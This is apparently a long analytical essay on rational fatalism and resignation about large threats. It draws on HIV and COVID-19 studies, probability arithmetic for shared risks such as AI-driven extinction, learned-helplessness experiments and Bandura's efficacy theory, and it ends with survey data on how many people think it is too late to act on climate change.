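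The pattern also doesn't fit the formula very well. In Kerwin's version of the calculation, someone with four sex acts to consider should become fatalistic once the risk per act exceeds 22%. In the data, the reversal happened abruptly and only above about 80%. It also depended more on how common people thought HIV was among potential partners than on how easily they thought it spread. Kerwin suggests that people may follow a rough rule that a little exposure is safe but anything past some cutoff makes infection certain. That would still be fatalism about HIV, but less rational than the kind in the model.

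Kerwin's experiment showed that calming fatalists with good news can make them more careful. In the model, bad news should make people near the threshold less careful, but Kerwin didn't give anyone bad news, so this remains an inference.

### COVID-19 and social distancing

In late March 2020, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and three colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain (*Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). They tested whether beliefs about how easily COVID-19 spreads affect people's willingness to keep away from others. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to see either experts' highest or lowest estimate of how infectious the virus was.

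The registry entry, by Akesson (2020), in *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19*, describes how the researchers planned to use the random assignment. People who think a virus is very infectious may differ in many other ways from people who don't, so simply comparing them would be misleading. The researchers instead used only the differences in belief that the estimates had produced. (The registration itself dates from a month after they collected the data, so it didn't commit them to an analysis in advance.)

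The result suggested fatalism. In Kerwin's summary, people who came to see the virus as more contagious said they were less willing to practise social distancing.

This experiment is closer to a test of doom messages than the Malawi study, since some people saw a frightening number and others a milder one. But it measured only what people said they would do, and it is much easier to say you won't stay at home than to actually risk catching a virus. Under the rational fatalism model, people who start with low estimates should become more careful when the risk goes up, and only those with high estimates should give up. That pattern makes Kerwin's results persuasive, but Kerwin notes that Akesson and colleagues didn't see it. Perhaps nearly everyone was already past the threshold in March 2020, or perhaps something other than rational fatalism made people less willing to take precautions.

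Even someone certain to catch COVID-19 had reasons to keep their distance. They could still avoid infecting other people, and they could delay their own infection until hospitals had more beds and doctors had better treatments. The formula for a single all-or-nothing infection leaves out both benefits.

### One outcome for everybody

Human extinction is also all-or-nothing, but everyone shares the same outcome. Here the exposures are events that could each cause the disaster, such as separate companies building dangerous AI systems. If eleven companies each had an independent 50% chance of causing extinction, making one of them perfectly safe would lower the total risk by about 0.05 percentage points. A law that made all eleven perfectly safe would lower it by almost 100 percentage points. This may explain why a pessimist would have no interest in a single company's safety programme but campaign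 hard for an international halt.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If controlling a very capable AI turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy for most companies, and if it is hard, they may all fail for the same reason. In that case, solving the problem at one company could help the other ten if they copy the solution, so a single project might be worth far more than the table suggests.

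When a risk is shared, work that doubles the odds of survival (the chance of survival divided by the chance of disaster) adds much less to the chance of survival if disaster is nearly certain than if the chances are even. At a 50% chance of survival, doubling the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 raises the chance to 66.7%, a gain of 16.7 percentage points. At a 1% chance, doubling the odds from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99 raises the chance to 1.98%, a gain of just under 1 point. Researchers who think in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, count these as equal amounts of progress despite the difference in percentage points, and Yudkowsky has proposed measuring work on AI survival in this way.

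Suppose a project would double the odds of survival. A person who thinks we have a 1% chance may reasonably value it about a seventeenth as much as a person who thinks we have an even chance. Optimists also have less to gain, since doubling the odds at a 99% chance adds only half a percentage point. The gain is largest when the chance is about 41% and shrinks toward either extreme.

If the chance of survival is 1%, doubling the odds seven times would raise it to about 56%, and each doubling would add more than the one before. The early work looks nearly worthless on its own, but the later work depends on it. As with the eleven exposures, judging one step at a time makes a large effort look worse than it is.

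A given measure also won't necessarily double the odds of survival. In the earlier example, someone thought that a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe from 90% to 20%, which would multiply the odds of survival by 36. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether any available measure is that powerful, because that depends on AI and politics.

The 1% figure is uncertain. A pessimist might be 90% sure that the chance of survival is 1% but allow a 10% chance that it is really 50%. A project that would double the odds of survival in either case would then add about 2.5 percentage points on average. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the possibility that the person is too pessimistic, which they can act on without feeling hopeful.

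### When the damage comes in degrees

If each exposure does its own damage, however, a higher risk makes protection more valuable. Suppose that eleven storms each have a 50% chance of destroying a different house, and that you can protect one of the houses. You save half a house on average, whatever happens to the other ten. With the infection, avoiding one of eleven exposures at the same 50% risk lowered the chance of harm by only 0.05 percentage points, so protecting the house prevents about a thousand times as much expected damage.

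Damage from climate change mostly increases gradually with warming. If each extra tenth of a degree does more harm than the last, avoiding the next tenth becomes more valuable as the world gets hotter. Fatalism can be rational only where there are thresholds. For example, if a town will lose its only glacier at either 2.5 or 2.8 degrees of warming, keeping warming to 2.5 won't save the glacier, though it may still prevent some droughts. People can also make gradual damage look all-or-nothing by treating a target, such as two degrees, as the only thing that counts.

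Although extinction doesn't come in degrees, it might be delayed. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, a measure that delayed this by a year would still give about eight billion people another year of life. A complete fatalist about a disaster can therefore have an excellent reason to try to postpone it. They could also try to reduce lesser harms from AI in the meantime, as Bendell wants people to reduce suffering during a collapse that he considers inevitable.

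### One person's share and very large stakes

Even if a sweeping measure would work, one person can do little to bring it about. Suppose a million people campaign for a treaty and together raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points. Each of them adds one ten-millionth on average. If the treaty would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point, each campaigner has reduced that risk by an average of one billionth.

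For a selfish person, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving their own life isn't worth an afternoon at a march. But the disaster would kill about eight billion people, so lowering the risk by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. When a cause affects everyone, the size of the population makes each person's share small, but it also makes the stakes large. Someone who also cares about strangers therefore can't dismiss the march just because their share is tiny.

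However, the next person to join a campaign may add much less than the average, either because it already has more than enough supporters to win or because it is so far short that one more makes no difference. They add much more if the campaign is close to succeeding, or if their joining encourages other people to join.

When the stakes are very large, an action can be worth taking even if its effect is small. The project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.98% does much less than it would at even odds, but with eight billion lives at stake it saves about 78 million on average. That would justify nearly any sacrifice, if the estimate were right. Rational fatalism about one's own health is much easier to justify, because avoiding 0.05 percentage points of risk to one person may be worth less than an evening's pleasure.

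The argument that large stakes justify acting on small probabilities has limits. If the stakes are big enough, multiplying them by even an absurdly small probability gives an enormous number, and many people doubt that they should live by such numbers. Estimates of tiny effects are also unreliable. If you think that your letter to a senator lowers the risk by one billionth, you should worry that it might actually raise the risk, since a badly argued letter could put the senator off. Large stakes also don't help you choose between two ways of reducing the same risk, because they multiply the value of both. You would still need to know which one reduces the risk more for the same effort. Large stakes also don't justify an action that has no effect on the risk.

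Pessimism can also change how much a person gives up by acting. Someone who expects the world to end in ten years loses little by spending their pension savings on a campaign, but they may find an evening with their children more precious and so harder to give up. Whether pessimism makes activism a smaller or larger sacrifice depends on what they would otherwise have done with the money or time.

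### Which fatalist inferences are valid?

| Inference | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| "It will happen whatever anyone does, so trying to prevent it is pointless." | The probability is the same under every available course of action. Delay and lesser harms may still be worth working on. |
| "The risk is so high that one more precaution isn't worth it." | The harm is all-or-nothing, the other sources of risk will remain, and the small reduction is worth less than it costs. |
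| "The risk is so high that no effort is worth it." | The sweeping measures are also unavailable, ineffective or too costly. High risk alone usually makes them more valuable. |
| "We have missed the target, so it is too late." | Nothing matters except the target. |
| "My share is too small to matter." | One's effect on the outcome, multiplied by everything one cares about in it, is worth less than the effort. |
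| "Others won't act, so I shouldn't either." | One's contribution achieves nothing without theirs and can't influence what they do. |

We should expect a rational fatalist to drop small precautions against an all-or-nothing harm, keep supporting large measures that might work, and become more careful on learning that the risk is lower than they feared, as the most frightened people in Zomba did. Rational fatalism doesn't explain why someone who believes a treaty could prevent the disaster, and could easily support the treaty, still does nothing.

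## Does research on helplessness explain resignation about large threats?

People who have failed repeatedly may stop looking for solutions, even when an easy one is available. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, and it might explain why some people don't try to act on large threats. Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017) apply the idea to the climate in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*. They suggest that people who believe climate change is unstoppable may "just lie down and take it", like the dogs in the original experiments. But those dogs had received electric shocks they couldn't escape, which is very different from reading bad news.

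### The dogs that stopped trying

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) describe strapping dogs into a harness and giving them electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. A day later, they put each dog in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it started. If the dog didn't jump, the trial ended a minute after the lights dimmed.

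Only one of eight dogs that had received no shocks in the harness never escaped a shock in ten trials. In each of three groups of eight dogs that had been shocked in the harness, three to five never escaped. These dogs barked and ran about at first, like the others, but soon went quiet and waited for the shock to end. They could jump, and some hopped over the barrier between trials.

Overmier and Seligman tested two simple explanations for the dogs' failure to escape and found evidence against both. One was that the dogs had learned some way of tensing or moving in the harness that later interfered with jumping, but dogs the researchers had temporarily paralysed during the first shocks also failed to escape later. The other was that the dogs had got used to being shocked, but a stronger shock in the shuttle box didn't get them moving either.

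This experiment couldn't show whether the dogs became passive because they couldn't control the shocks or simply because the shocks were unpleasant. *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) separated these explanations by adding dogs that could turn the shocks off. Dogs in the escape group could end each of 64 shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing. Each shock in the yoked group lasted as long as that shock had lasted on average in the escape group, so both groups got the same amount of shock overall. A third group got no shocks. The researchers put all three groups in the shuttle box, the first two a day after their shocks.

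| Group | Shocks in the harness | Dogs that failed to escape in at least nine of ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Could end them | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | Could not end them | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| No shock | None | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the escape group for not learning to use the panel. Still, a difference of six dogs to none is hard to attribute to chance.

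Seligman and Maier's explanation resembles the formula for the value of an action, which depends on the difference between the outcomes with and without it. In the harness, the chance that a shock would end was the same whether or not a yoked dog pressed the panel. Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs learned this and expected it to be true in the shuttle box too, where it was false. A helpless dog is therefore like a fatalist who was right about one situation and wrongly applies the lesson to another, whereas a rational fatalist would see that jumping works and would jump.

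In a second experiment, earlier experience of control prevented helplessness. Dogs that had first spent a session escaping shocks in the shuttle box still escaped normally after a session of inescapable shocks in the harness. They also pressed the useless panels in the harness more than other dogs did. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) describe how they cured helpless dogs by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock.

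### A loud tone and a dead button

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, ran a similar experiment on 96 psychology students, using an unpleasant 110-decibel tone instead of shocks. A third heard the tone 30 times and could stop it by pressing a button. Another third heard it 30 times with a button that did nothing, although they had been told there was something they could do. The rest skipped this stage. Everyone then moved to a different device, where they could stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side.

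Students who had used the dead button failed to stop the tone in more than half of the 18 trials. Those who had used the working button failed in 13%, and those who had skipped the first stage failed in 11%.

In Hiroto's experiment, students with a dead button heard the noise for five seconds each time, while those with a working button heard it for 1.4 seconds on average, so some of the difference could come from the extra noise, although both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect also spread between quite different tasks. Inescapable noise made people worse at solving anagrams, and insoluble problems made them worse at escaping noise. It is less clear that such people are helpless in the way the dogs were. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* mentions the criticism that people who fail at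 unsolvable anagrams may simply be stressed.

### Why people think they failed

People who fail also ask themselves why, and two people can answer differently after the same failure. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, revised the theory to take account of this. In the revised theory, people's passivity depends on how they explain their lack of control, and explanations differ in three ways:

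- An internal explanation blames something about oneself, while an external one blames circumstances that would have defeated anyone. This mostly affects self-esteem.
- A stable cause will still be there next time, while an unstable one may not be. This affects how long the passivity lasts.
- A global cause affects many areas of life, while a specific one affects only the task at hand. This affects how far the passivity spreads.

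If someone campaigns for a climate law, loses, and then says that nothing can be done, the theory's predictions depend on the reason they give.

| Explanation | Type | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm useless at persuading anyone of anything." | Internal, stable, global | They give up on campaigns of every kind and think less of themselves. |
| "I organised that petition badly." | Internal, unstable, specific | They try again. |
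| "This government won't listen about the climate." | External, unstable, specific | They wait for the next government or work on something else. |
| "People are selfish and always will be." | External, stable, global | They lose hope for other causes too, but keep their self-respect. |

Franzen's pessimism about human nature sounds like the last of these. But he recommended local causes that people could win, so he seems to have confined his pessimism to problems that require worldwide cooperation.

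The theory describes how an explanation affects people, whether or not it is correct. The dogs in the shuttle box were mistaken, since they could have escaped. But a campaigner who thinks the government won't listen may be right, and in that case it is sensible to work on something else.

### How the theory turned round

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed the original theory that animals learn to be helpless, after decades of research on the brain. They now think that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that animals have to learn that they have control.

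*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the brain circuit behind helplessness, which researchers have worked out mostly in rats. Prolonged shocks strongly activate cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These cells release serotonin into regions that govern fear and escape, which makes the animal fearful and passive. If a rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, detects that turning the wheel works. It then quiets the dorsal raphe, and the passivity doesn't develop.

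The best evidence comes from experiments that separated having control from this brain response. When researchers switched off the medial prefrontal cortex in rats that could end the shocks, the rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had never had control. When researchers used a drug to activate the same region in rats that couldn't end the shocks, those rats later escaped well.

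The circuit also explains why the effect of inescapable shock fades, which had puzzled researchers since the first experiments. Overmier and Seligman found that the effect was gone after 48 hours, which is odd if the dogs had learned a lasting lesson about the world. In rats, shocks make the dorsal raphe oversensitive for only a few days. The protection that comes from having control can last much longer. Rats that had control over shocks in adolescence were still protected 56 days later, as adults.

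(Helplessness can last longer in some conditions. Seligman and Maier waited a week and retested the six yoked dogs that had failed in the shuttle box, and five of them failed every trial again. These dogs had by then been shocked in the box as well, and the researchers suggested that being back in it might have revived their earlier emotional state.)

This affects the idea that doom talk teaches people to give up. In the original theory, people become passive by learning that nothing they do matters, which they could plausibly learn from a newspaper. If the revised theory is right, passivity doesn't have to be learned, and people who stay active under prolonged stress do so because their actions worked at some point. Giving people experience of succeeding at something would then prevent resignation better than removing gloomy articles from their reading. But those articles may still contribute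 to resignation. Regardless of what happens in a rat's brainstem, people can come to believe that action is useless by reading that it is, and they may stop trying because of that belief.

Not everyone accepts the reversal. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argues that there isn't enough evidence to deny that animals can learn helplessness. In *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) report similar findings about the brain but still write that repeatedly perceiving a lack of control can lead to learned helplessness.

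The research also has a large gap, because until recently nearly all of it used male rats. Female rats learned to turn the wheel just as well, but control didn't protect them. They seemed to rely on a brain system for habits, and when researchers shifted them away from that system, control did protect them. Baratta and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether people show the same sex difference. *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, suggests that the same general region matters in healthy adults, but that is far from showing that passivity works the same way in people as in rats.

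### Can a forecast make someone helpless?

The dogs in the helplessness experiments gave up after trying and failing to stop earlier shocks, but most people who read that civilisation is doomed have not tried and failed to save it. People also get very little feedback on their efforts. The dogs could find out within seconds whether pressing a panel had stopped a shock, but someone who cuts their emissions will never see the drought they helped to prevent. Finally, the dogs could have ended the later shocks with one easy jump, whereas no ordinary person can end climate change or the race to build more powerful AI alone.

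Campaigners who have lost for decades more closely resemble the dogs in the helplessness experiments. David Suzuki watched the world fail to act on the 1988 warning for 37 years before he said it was too late. But he then wanted environmentalists to put their effort into communities, whereas the helpless dogs stopped trying to escape. His case is weak evidence, because he is only one person and campaigners who gave up altogether are less likely to appear in the news.

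Hiroto's experiment included a small test of whether words can have a similar effect. Before the second task, he told half the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill and the other half that it was a guessing game whose answer he controlled. Both groups had the same task. Those who thought it was a guessing game avoided the tone in about 3 of the 18 trials by moving the knob before it began, compared with about 6 for those who thought it was a matter of skill. So telling people that they have little control can make them slower to act, but in this experiment it didn't make them any more likely to fail to stop the tone once it started.

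Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that climate helplessness differs from the laboratory effect. They write that people can feel helpless about the climate without having tried and failed, because they can infer from the size of the problem that their actions won't matter. That seems right, but it means that climate helplessness is a belief that one's actions won't work (low response efficacy), which is only loosely related to what happened to the dogs in the laboratory.

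### Telling people that their actions don't matter

In the larger of their two experiments, Salomon and colleagues randomly assigned 436 Americans to read one of two short articles about climate change. One said individual actions, such as using less water or turning down the heating, were easy and strongly affected a person's own carbon emissions. The other said such actions were difficult and had almost no effect on global emissions.

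| Average response | "Actions matter" | "Actions don't matter" |
|---|---|---|
| How effective individual action is (1 to 7) | 4.96 | 3.37 |
| Intention to save energy (1 to 7) | 4.85 | 4.48 |
| Wasting energy is a moral issue (1 to 7) | 4.76 | 4.40 |
| Climate policies supported (out of 7) | 4.24 | 4.18 |

People who read the discouraging article had weaker intentions to save energy than those who read the other one. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually count as small to moderate. Salomon and colleagues think this was partly because people are less likely to see leaving the heating on as morally wrong if they think it does no harm. But which article people read made no detectable difference to their support for policies such as tax credits for electric cars.

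These readers resemble the traveller who won't give up flying but favours a carbon tax. The result is some evidence against the worry that one discouraging message will make readers give up on everything, though the experiment didn't measure protests, petitions or donations.

With only two groups, this experiment couldn't show whether the discouraging article had lowered intentions or the encouraging one had raised them. Another experiment, with 296 people, added a group that read only a general description of climate change. Immediately afterwards, intentions averaged 4.25 in the discouraged group, 4.50 in the comparison group and 4.80 in the encouraged group. When 221 of them answered again about a week later, the difference in intentions had disappeared. The groups differed slightly in how much energy they said they had saved that week, with averages of 4.27, 4.42 and 4.43 on a seven-point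 scale.

The discouraged readers reported saving slightly more energy than usual on average, though their improvement was smaller than the others'. Salomon and colleagues describe them as having increased their energy use, but the scale asked people to compare their week with a typical one, and the discouraged readers' average was on the energy-saving side of the midpoint, 4. These are also self-reports, and people can guess which answers look good in a survey about saving energy.

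The discouraging article said that the actions were hard as well as ineffective, so we can't tell which claim put people off. It also compared a household's emissions cuts with the whole world's emissions, while the encouraging article compared them with the household's own emissions.

Both comparisons can be accurate. Salomon and colleagues cite an American government estimate that the changes they described would save 6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per household each year. That is a large amount for one family but less than a five-billionth of the 34 billion tonnes the world was emitting each year. If every American household did the same, global emissions would fall by about 2%. An honest message meant to encourage people would therefore have to describe what many people could do together, and neither article tested such a message.

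Neither article was doomist. They differed on whether one person's actions matter, and a reader could accept the discouraging article and still think governments could solve the problem.

Landry, Gifford and colleagues (2018), in *Learned helplessness moderates the relationship between environmental concern and behavior*, report that the link between how much people care about the environment and what they do about it depends on how helpless they feel. This fits the idea that people need to believe they have some influence before they act on their concern. But this pattern can't show that people learned their helplessness from failure, or that they felt helpless before they stopped acting.

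### What makes people try

The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of motivation fits these results better. It holds that people attempt something only if they believe that they can do it (self-efficacy) and that doing it will work (response efficacy). Someone may be sure that they could write to their senator every week but equally sure that the senator would ignore them. Bandura later added collective efficacy, a group's shared belief that it can succeed by acting together, which matters most for problems that nobody can solve alone.

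According to Bandura, success is the strongest influence on people's beliefs about their own abilities, which fits the finding that rats and dogs with experience of control go on trying. But people also form these beliefs by watching others like them succeed or fail and by listening to what others say, and their mood and stress affect how capable they feel. So the theory can explain how someone with no history of failure might lose heart after reading an article.

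The explanation that people give up because they doubt action will work also has better evidence when they have only heard about a threat. Salomon and colleagues changed people's beliefs about what works, and their intentions changed too, without their first having to experience failure. They also cite health research in which people were more likely to intend to stop smoking or use condoms if they believed that doing so would improve their health.

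In a survey of 145 people, Salomon and colleagues found that those who thought individual action was effective intended to save more energy. But this relationship shrank by more than half once the researchers accounted for political views, worry and belief in climate change. A strong belief in collective efficacy could even discourage action, since someone who is sure that a campaign will win may leave the work to others.

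Most people have never tried to do anything about the risk of AI catastrophe. The theories make different predictions about them.

| Theory | What it predicts for someone who has never tried to act |
|---|---|
| Original learned helplessness | They will try, unless failures elsewhere have taught them that trying is useless. |
| The 1978 revision | They will hold back if they blame past failures on lasting causes that would defeat them here as well. |
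| The 2016 revision | Prolonged harm could make them passive, especially if they have little experience of control. Reading a forecast isn't that kind of harm. |
| Bandura's efficacy theory | They will try if they think that they or their group can do something that would help. Other people's successes, and what they read, can change their minds. |

Only Bandura's theory explains how a frightening article about AI could directly discourage a reader who has never tried to act, and it also allows for the article to encourage them. An article that raises a reader's p(doom) would give them more reason to act if it also persuaded them that public pressure could bring about an international halt, and less if it persuaded them that no government will ever agree to one.

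## How many people think it is too late?

When pollsters asked adults in Canada and the United States directly in 2025, only between 9% and 16% said it was too late to act on climate change. The much larger figures that people often quote, including one suggesting that most young people think humanity is doomed, come from questions about people's fears or about what governments will do.

### Asking people directly

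Ross surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,431 Canadians between 28 August and 3 September 2025. Between 11% and 12% of them were climate doomers, meaning they believed climate action no longer matters. But respondents put doomers' share of the population at 42%.

The survey took place about two months after David Suzuki's "it's too late" interview, and about 18% of respondents, or roughly 260 people, recalled the headline. Of these, 54% had discussed it with people around them, and the most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. A single survey can't show whether the headline turned anyone into a doomer, and someone can feel helpless after reading it without concluding that action is pointless.

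*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, includes the US survey question closest to strict fatalism. It asked 1,040 adults, from 1 to 12 May 2025, whether they agreed that "it's already too late to do anything about global warming". Of these, 16% agreed, though only 3% agreed strongly; 60% disagreed, and 18% said they didn't know.

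Later that month, YouGov's *Climate Change* asked 1,137 adult citizens to choose the statement closest to their view, and 11% chose "It is already too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change". When YouGov polled another 1,126 people in December 2025, 9% chose it.

Fewer people chose YouGov's statement, even though it should be easier to accept, since a person can think the worst effects are now unavoidable and still think that cutting emissions would prevent a lot of other damage. This is probably because of how the pollsters asked. The Yale and George Mason respondents could only agree or disagree with a single pessimistic statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever a survey says. YouGov's respondents could instead say that the worst effects are still avoidable but only with a drastic change, and 44% of them did so in May. Some of them might have agreed that it is too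 late if that had been the only pessimistic option. The samples also differ, because YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers and the other was recruited at random.

Even the 16% may include people who aren't fatalists about a catastrophe. Someone who thinks warming is natural and harmless could agree there is nothing to be done about it.

The best-known international figure comes from Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide*, which reports that a fifth of respondents under 35 said it was "too late to fix climate change". Ipsos surveyed 19,520 people aged 16 to 74 online in 27 countries from 18 January to 5 February 2021. The phrase "too late to fix" is ambiguous, because "fix" could mean returning the climate to normal, which is out of reach for centuries, or stopping climate change from getting worse.

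### Why other surveys give much larger figures

In March 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,524 American adults how likely it was that countries, including the United States, "will collectively do enough to avoid the worst impacts from climate change" (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). About six in ten said this would probably or definitely not happen, including 69% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

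This is a forecast about governments, and people can make it while thinking that governments could still succeed if they tried. Among the same Democrats, 92% supported American participation in international efforts on climate change. If 69% expect the world's governments to do too little and 92% want their own government to take part, at least 61% must hold both views.

American surveys have asked about all four of the attitudes that people call "doomerism", and the answers are very different.

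| Attitude | What people said | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is fixed | It is already too late to do anything | 16% | Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, May 2025 |
| My action is negligible | One individual's actions won't make any difference | 44% | Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, May 2025 |
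| Others will not act | Countries won't do enough to avoid the worst impacts | About 60% | Kennedy and Pula, March 2026 |
| Alarm | We can still avoid the worst effects, but only with drastic change | 40% | YouGov, December 2025 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one person can hold several of these views. A journalist could report that either 16% or 60% of Americans have given up on the climate, depending on which view they count as giving up.

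For *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Finland, the United States, Nigeria and the Philippines. Of those surveyed, 56% believed that "humanity is doomed", according to *How children make sense of climate change*, a later study of parents and children.

The wording of the question affects what the answers mean. Ritchie's *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* reproduces it as "Does climate change make you think that", followed by a list of statements that included "humanity is doomed", "the future is frightening" and "people have failed to take care of the planet". A person can truthfully say yes if the thought has crossed their mind. They might also say yes out of alarm, meaning that humanity is heading for disaster unless it changes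 course, and the question gave them no way to say so.

In the Ipsos survey from the same year, only 20% of respondents under 35 said it was too late. The two surveys covered different countries and somewhat different ages, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of 36 percentage points. Most of the young people who said that humanity was doomed would probably not have said that it was too late to do anything. Their answers are good evidence that many young people are frightened, but they don't reliably show how many are fatalists.

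Questions about extinction also give larger figures. In YouGov's May 2025 poll, 8% of Americans thought climate change was very likely to cause human extinction, and another 20% thought it somewhat likely. The combined 28% is more than twice the share who said in the same poll that it was too late to avoid the worst effects. So at least some people who think extinction is likely also think it is avoidable, or aren't sure.

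### Who are the fatalists?

YouGov's poll of May 2025 gives a breakdown by age and party.

| Group | Too late to avoid the worst effects | Avoidable, but only with drastic change |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 9% | 48% |
| Aged 30 to 44 | 13% | 45% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 11% | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 10% | 40% |
| Democrats | 13% | 65% |
| Independents | 12% | 43% |
| Republicans | 8% | 25% |

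Each group has 225 to 410 people, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. This table shows no sign that young Americans are especially fatalistic, but they do seem to be more frightened. In YouGov's December poll, 56% of adults under 30 expected to see catastrophic impacts of climate change in their lifetime, compared with 45% of older adults.

Across its 27 countries, Ipsos described younger people as 66% more fatalistic than older people about getting emissions down far enough. If that compares the shares who said it was too late, the share among older respondents would be about 12%. Within every country, older, richer and more educated people were also more optimistic, and people in more developed countries tended to be more optimistic than people in poorer ones. But people can be pessimistic about solving climate change without being fatalistic, if they think success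 is possible but unlikely. Online surveys also miss many people in poorer countries, especially older and rural people.

Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to think it is too late, which makes sense because people have to believe a threat is serious before they can despair about it. The difference is larger between 2024 voters for Kamala Harris (15%) and Donald Trump (6%). Still, Democrats and Republicans disagree far more about whether drastic change is needed than about whether it is too late.

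Men may be a little more fatalistic than women. YouGov found that 13% of men and 9% of women said it was too late. Re.Climate's *Unpacking Canadians’ Contradictory Beliefs About Climate Change, Pipelines and Renewables* quotes a researcher, Sonja Solomun, as saying that young men are the most doubtful that action works. But she was describing a rise in scepticism, so some of these young men may doubt that there is a problem.

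The share of doomers varies most with media use. Ross found that doomers were more common among Canadians who used social media heavily, and that up to 37% of people who used Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, identified as doomers. This figure is rough because Bluesky users were probably a small part of the sample of 1,431. People who are already gloomy about the climate may also spend more time online reading about it, or may prefer a network where others feel the same way, so the figure doesn't show that Bluesky makes people fatalistic.

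### Is fatalism becoming more common?

There is little sign that the share of people who think it is too late is growing in the United States, though few pollsters have asked the same question often enough to tell. The fall from 11% to 9% in YouGov's polls is well within the margin of error. The trend may be different in Canada, where Climate Access' *What do Canadians really think about climate change?* reports that growing segments of the public think it is "probably too late".

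Pessimism about other people's actions has clearly risen. The share of Democrats who told Pew that countries wouldn't do enough rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. Kennedy and Pula note that in the meantime the Trump administration had withdrawn from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions. Democrats who became more pessimistic may simply have been reacting to these changes, and a change of government could make them more hopeful again.

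More Americans also say they feel hopeless. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 2026) reports that 40% felt at least moderately hopeless about global warming in November 2025, up from 34% in May. Over the same period, the share who came across the subject in the media at least once a month rose only from 37% to 39%. This is slight evidence against the idea that a surge in gloomy coverage caused the rise in hopelessness, although coverage could have become gloomier without becoming more frequent.

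The rise may not last. Over the same six months, the share of Americans who said global warming was personally important to them fell from 64% to 59%, the lowest in ten years. But by April 2026 it was back up to 65%, according to the spring edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

### Thinking that everyone else has given up

Canadians overestimated the share of doomers by about 30 percentage points. People also underestimate how willing others are to help. Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), and 69% said they would contribute 1% of their income to fighting global warming. But on average, they guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would say the same, according to thinc.blog's *Support for Climate Action is International, Broad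 and Deep* (2024). People guessed too low in every country.

Canadians may have guessed 42% instead of 12% partly because people who don't know a percentage tend to guess near the middle, whatever the subject, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. This can't fully explain the global result, because a pull towards 50% would not bring a guess down from 69% to 43%. Those respondents seem to have been too pessimistic about other people, unless many of the 69% were exaggerating their own generosity. Telling an interviewer that you would give up 1% of your income is easier than doing it, so the guesses may be closer to the share who would really pay.

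An overestimate of other people's fatalism could discourage someone who isn't a fatalist at all. Suppose that a campaign needs the support of 70% of the public to win. A Canadian who thinks that 42% have given up will expect it to get 58% at most, and may not bother to join. In fact only about 12% have given up, so up to 88% could be persuaded. If enough people make the same mistake, the campaign fails. A person might also take the supposed 42% as evidence that the situation really is hopeless. (It could work the other way too, since someone who thinks that others have dropped out may feel that their own help is needed more.)

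Some evidence suggests that people's willingness to act depends on what others do. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries between March 2021 and March 2022, and found that they were more willing to adopt climate-friendly habits if others, particularly the rich, did too. It also describes an earlier experiment by Andre and colleagues, in which many American adults underestimated how much their fellow citizens did for the climate. Correcting this mistake made them more willing to act.

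A newer study, *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), is less encouraging. It reports on surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, who underestimated how many others supported climate action but overestimated how much others were doing about it. If that is typical, correcting both mistakes would show people that more of their neighbours care than they had thought, but that fewer have changed how they live.

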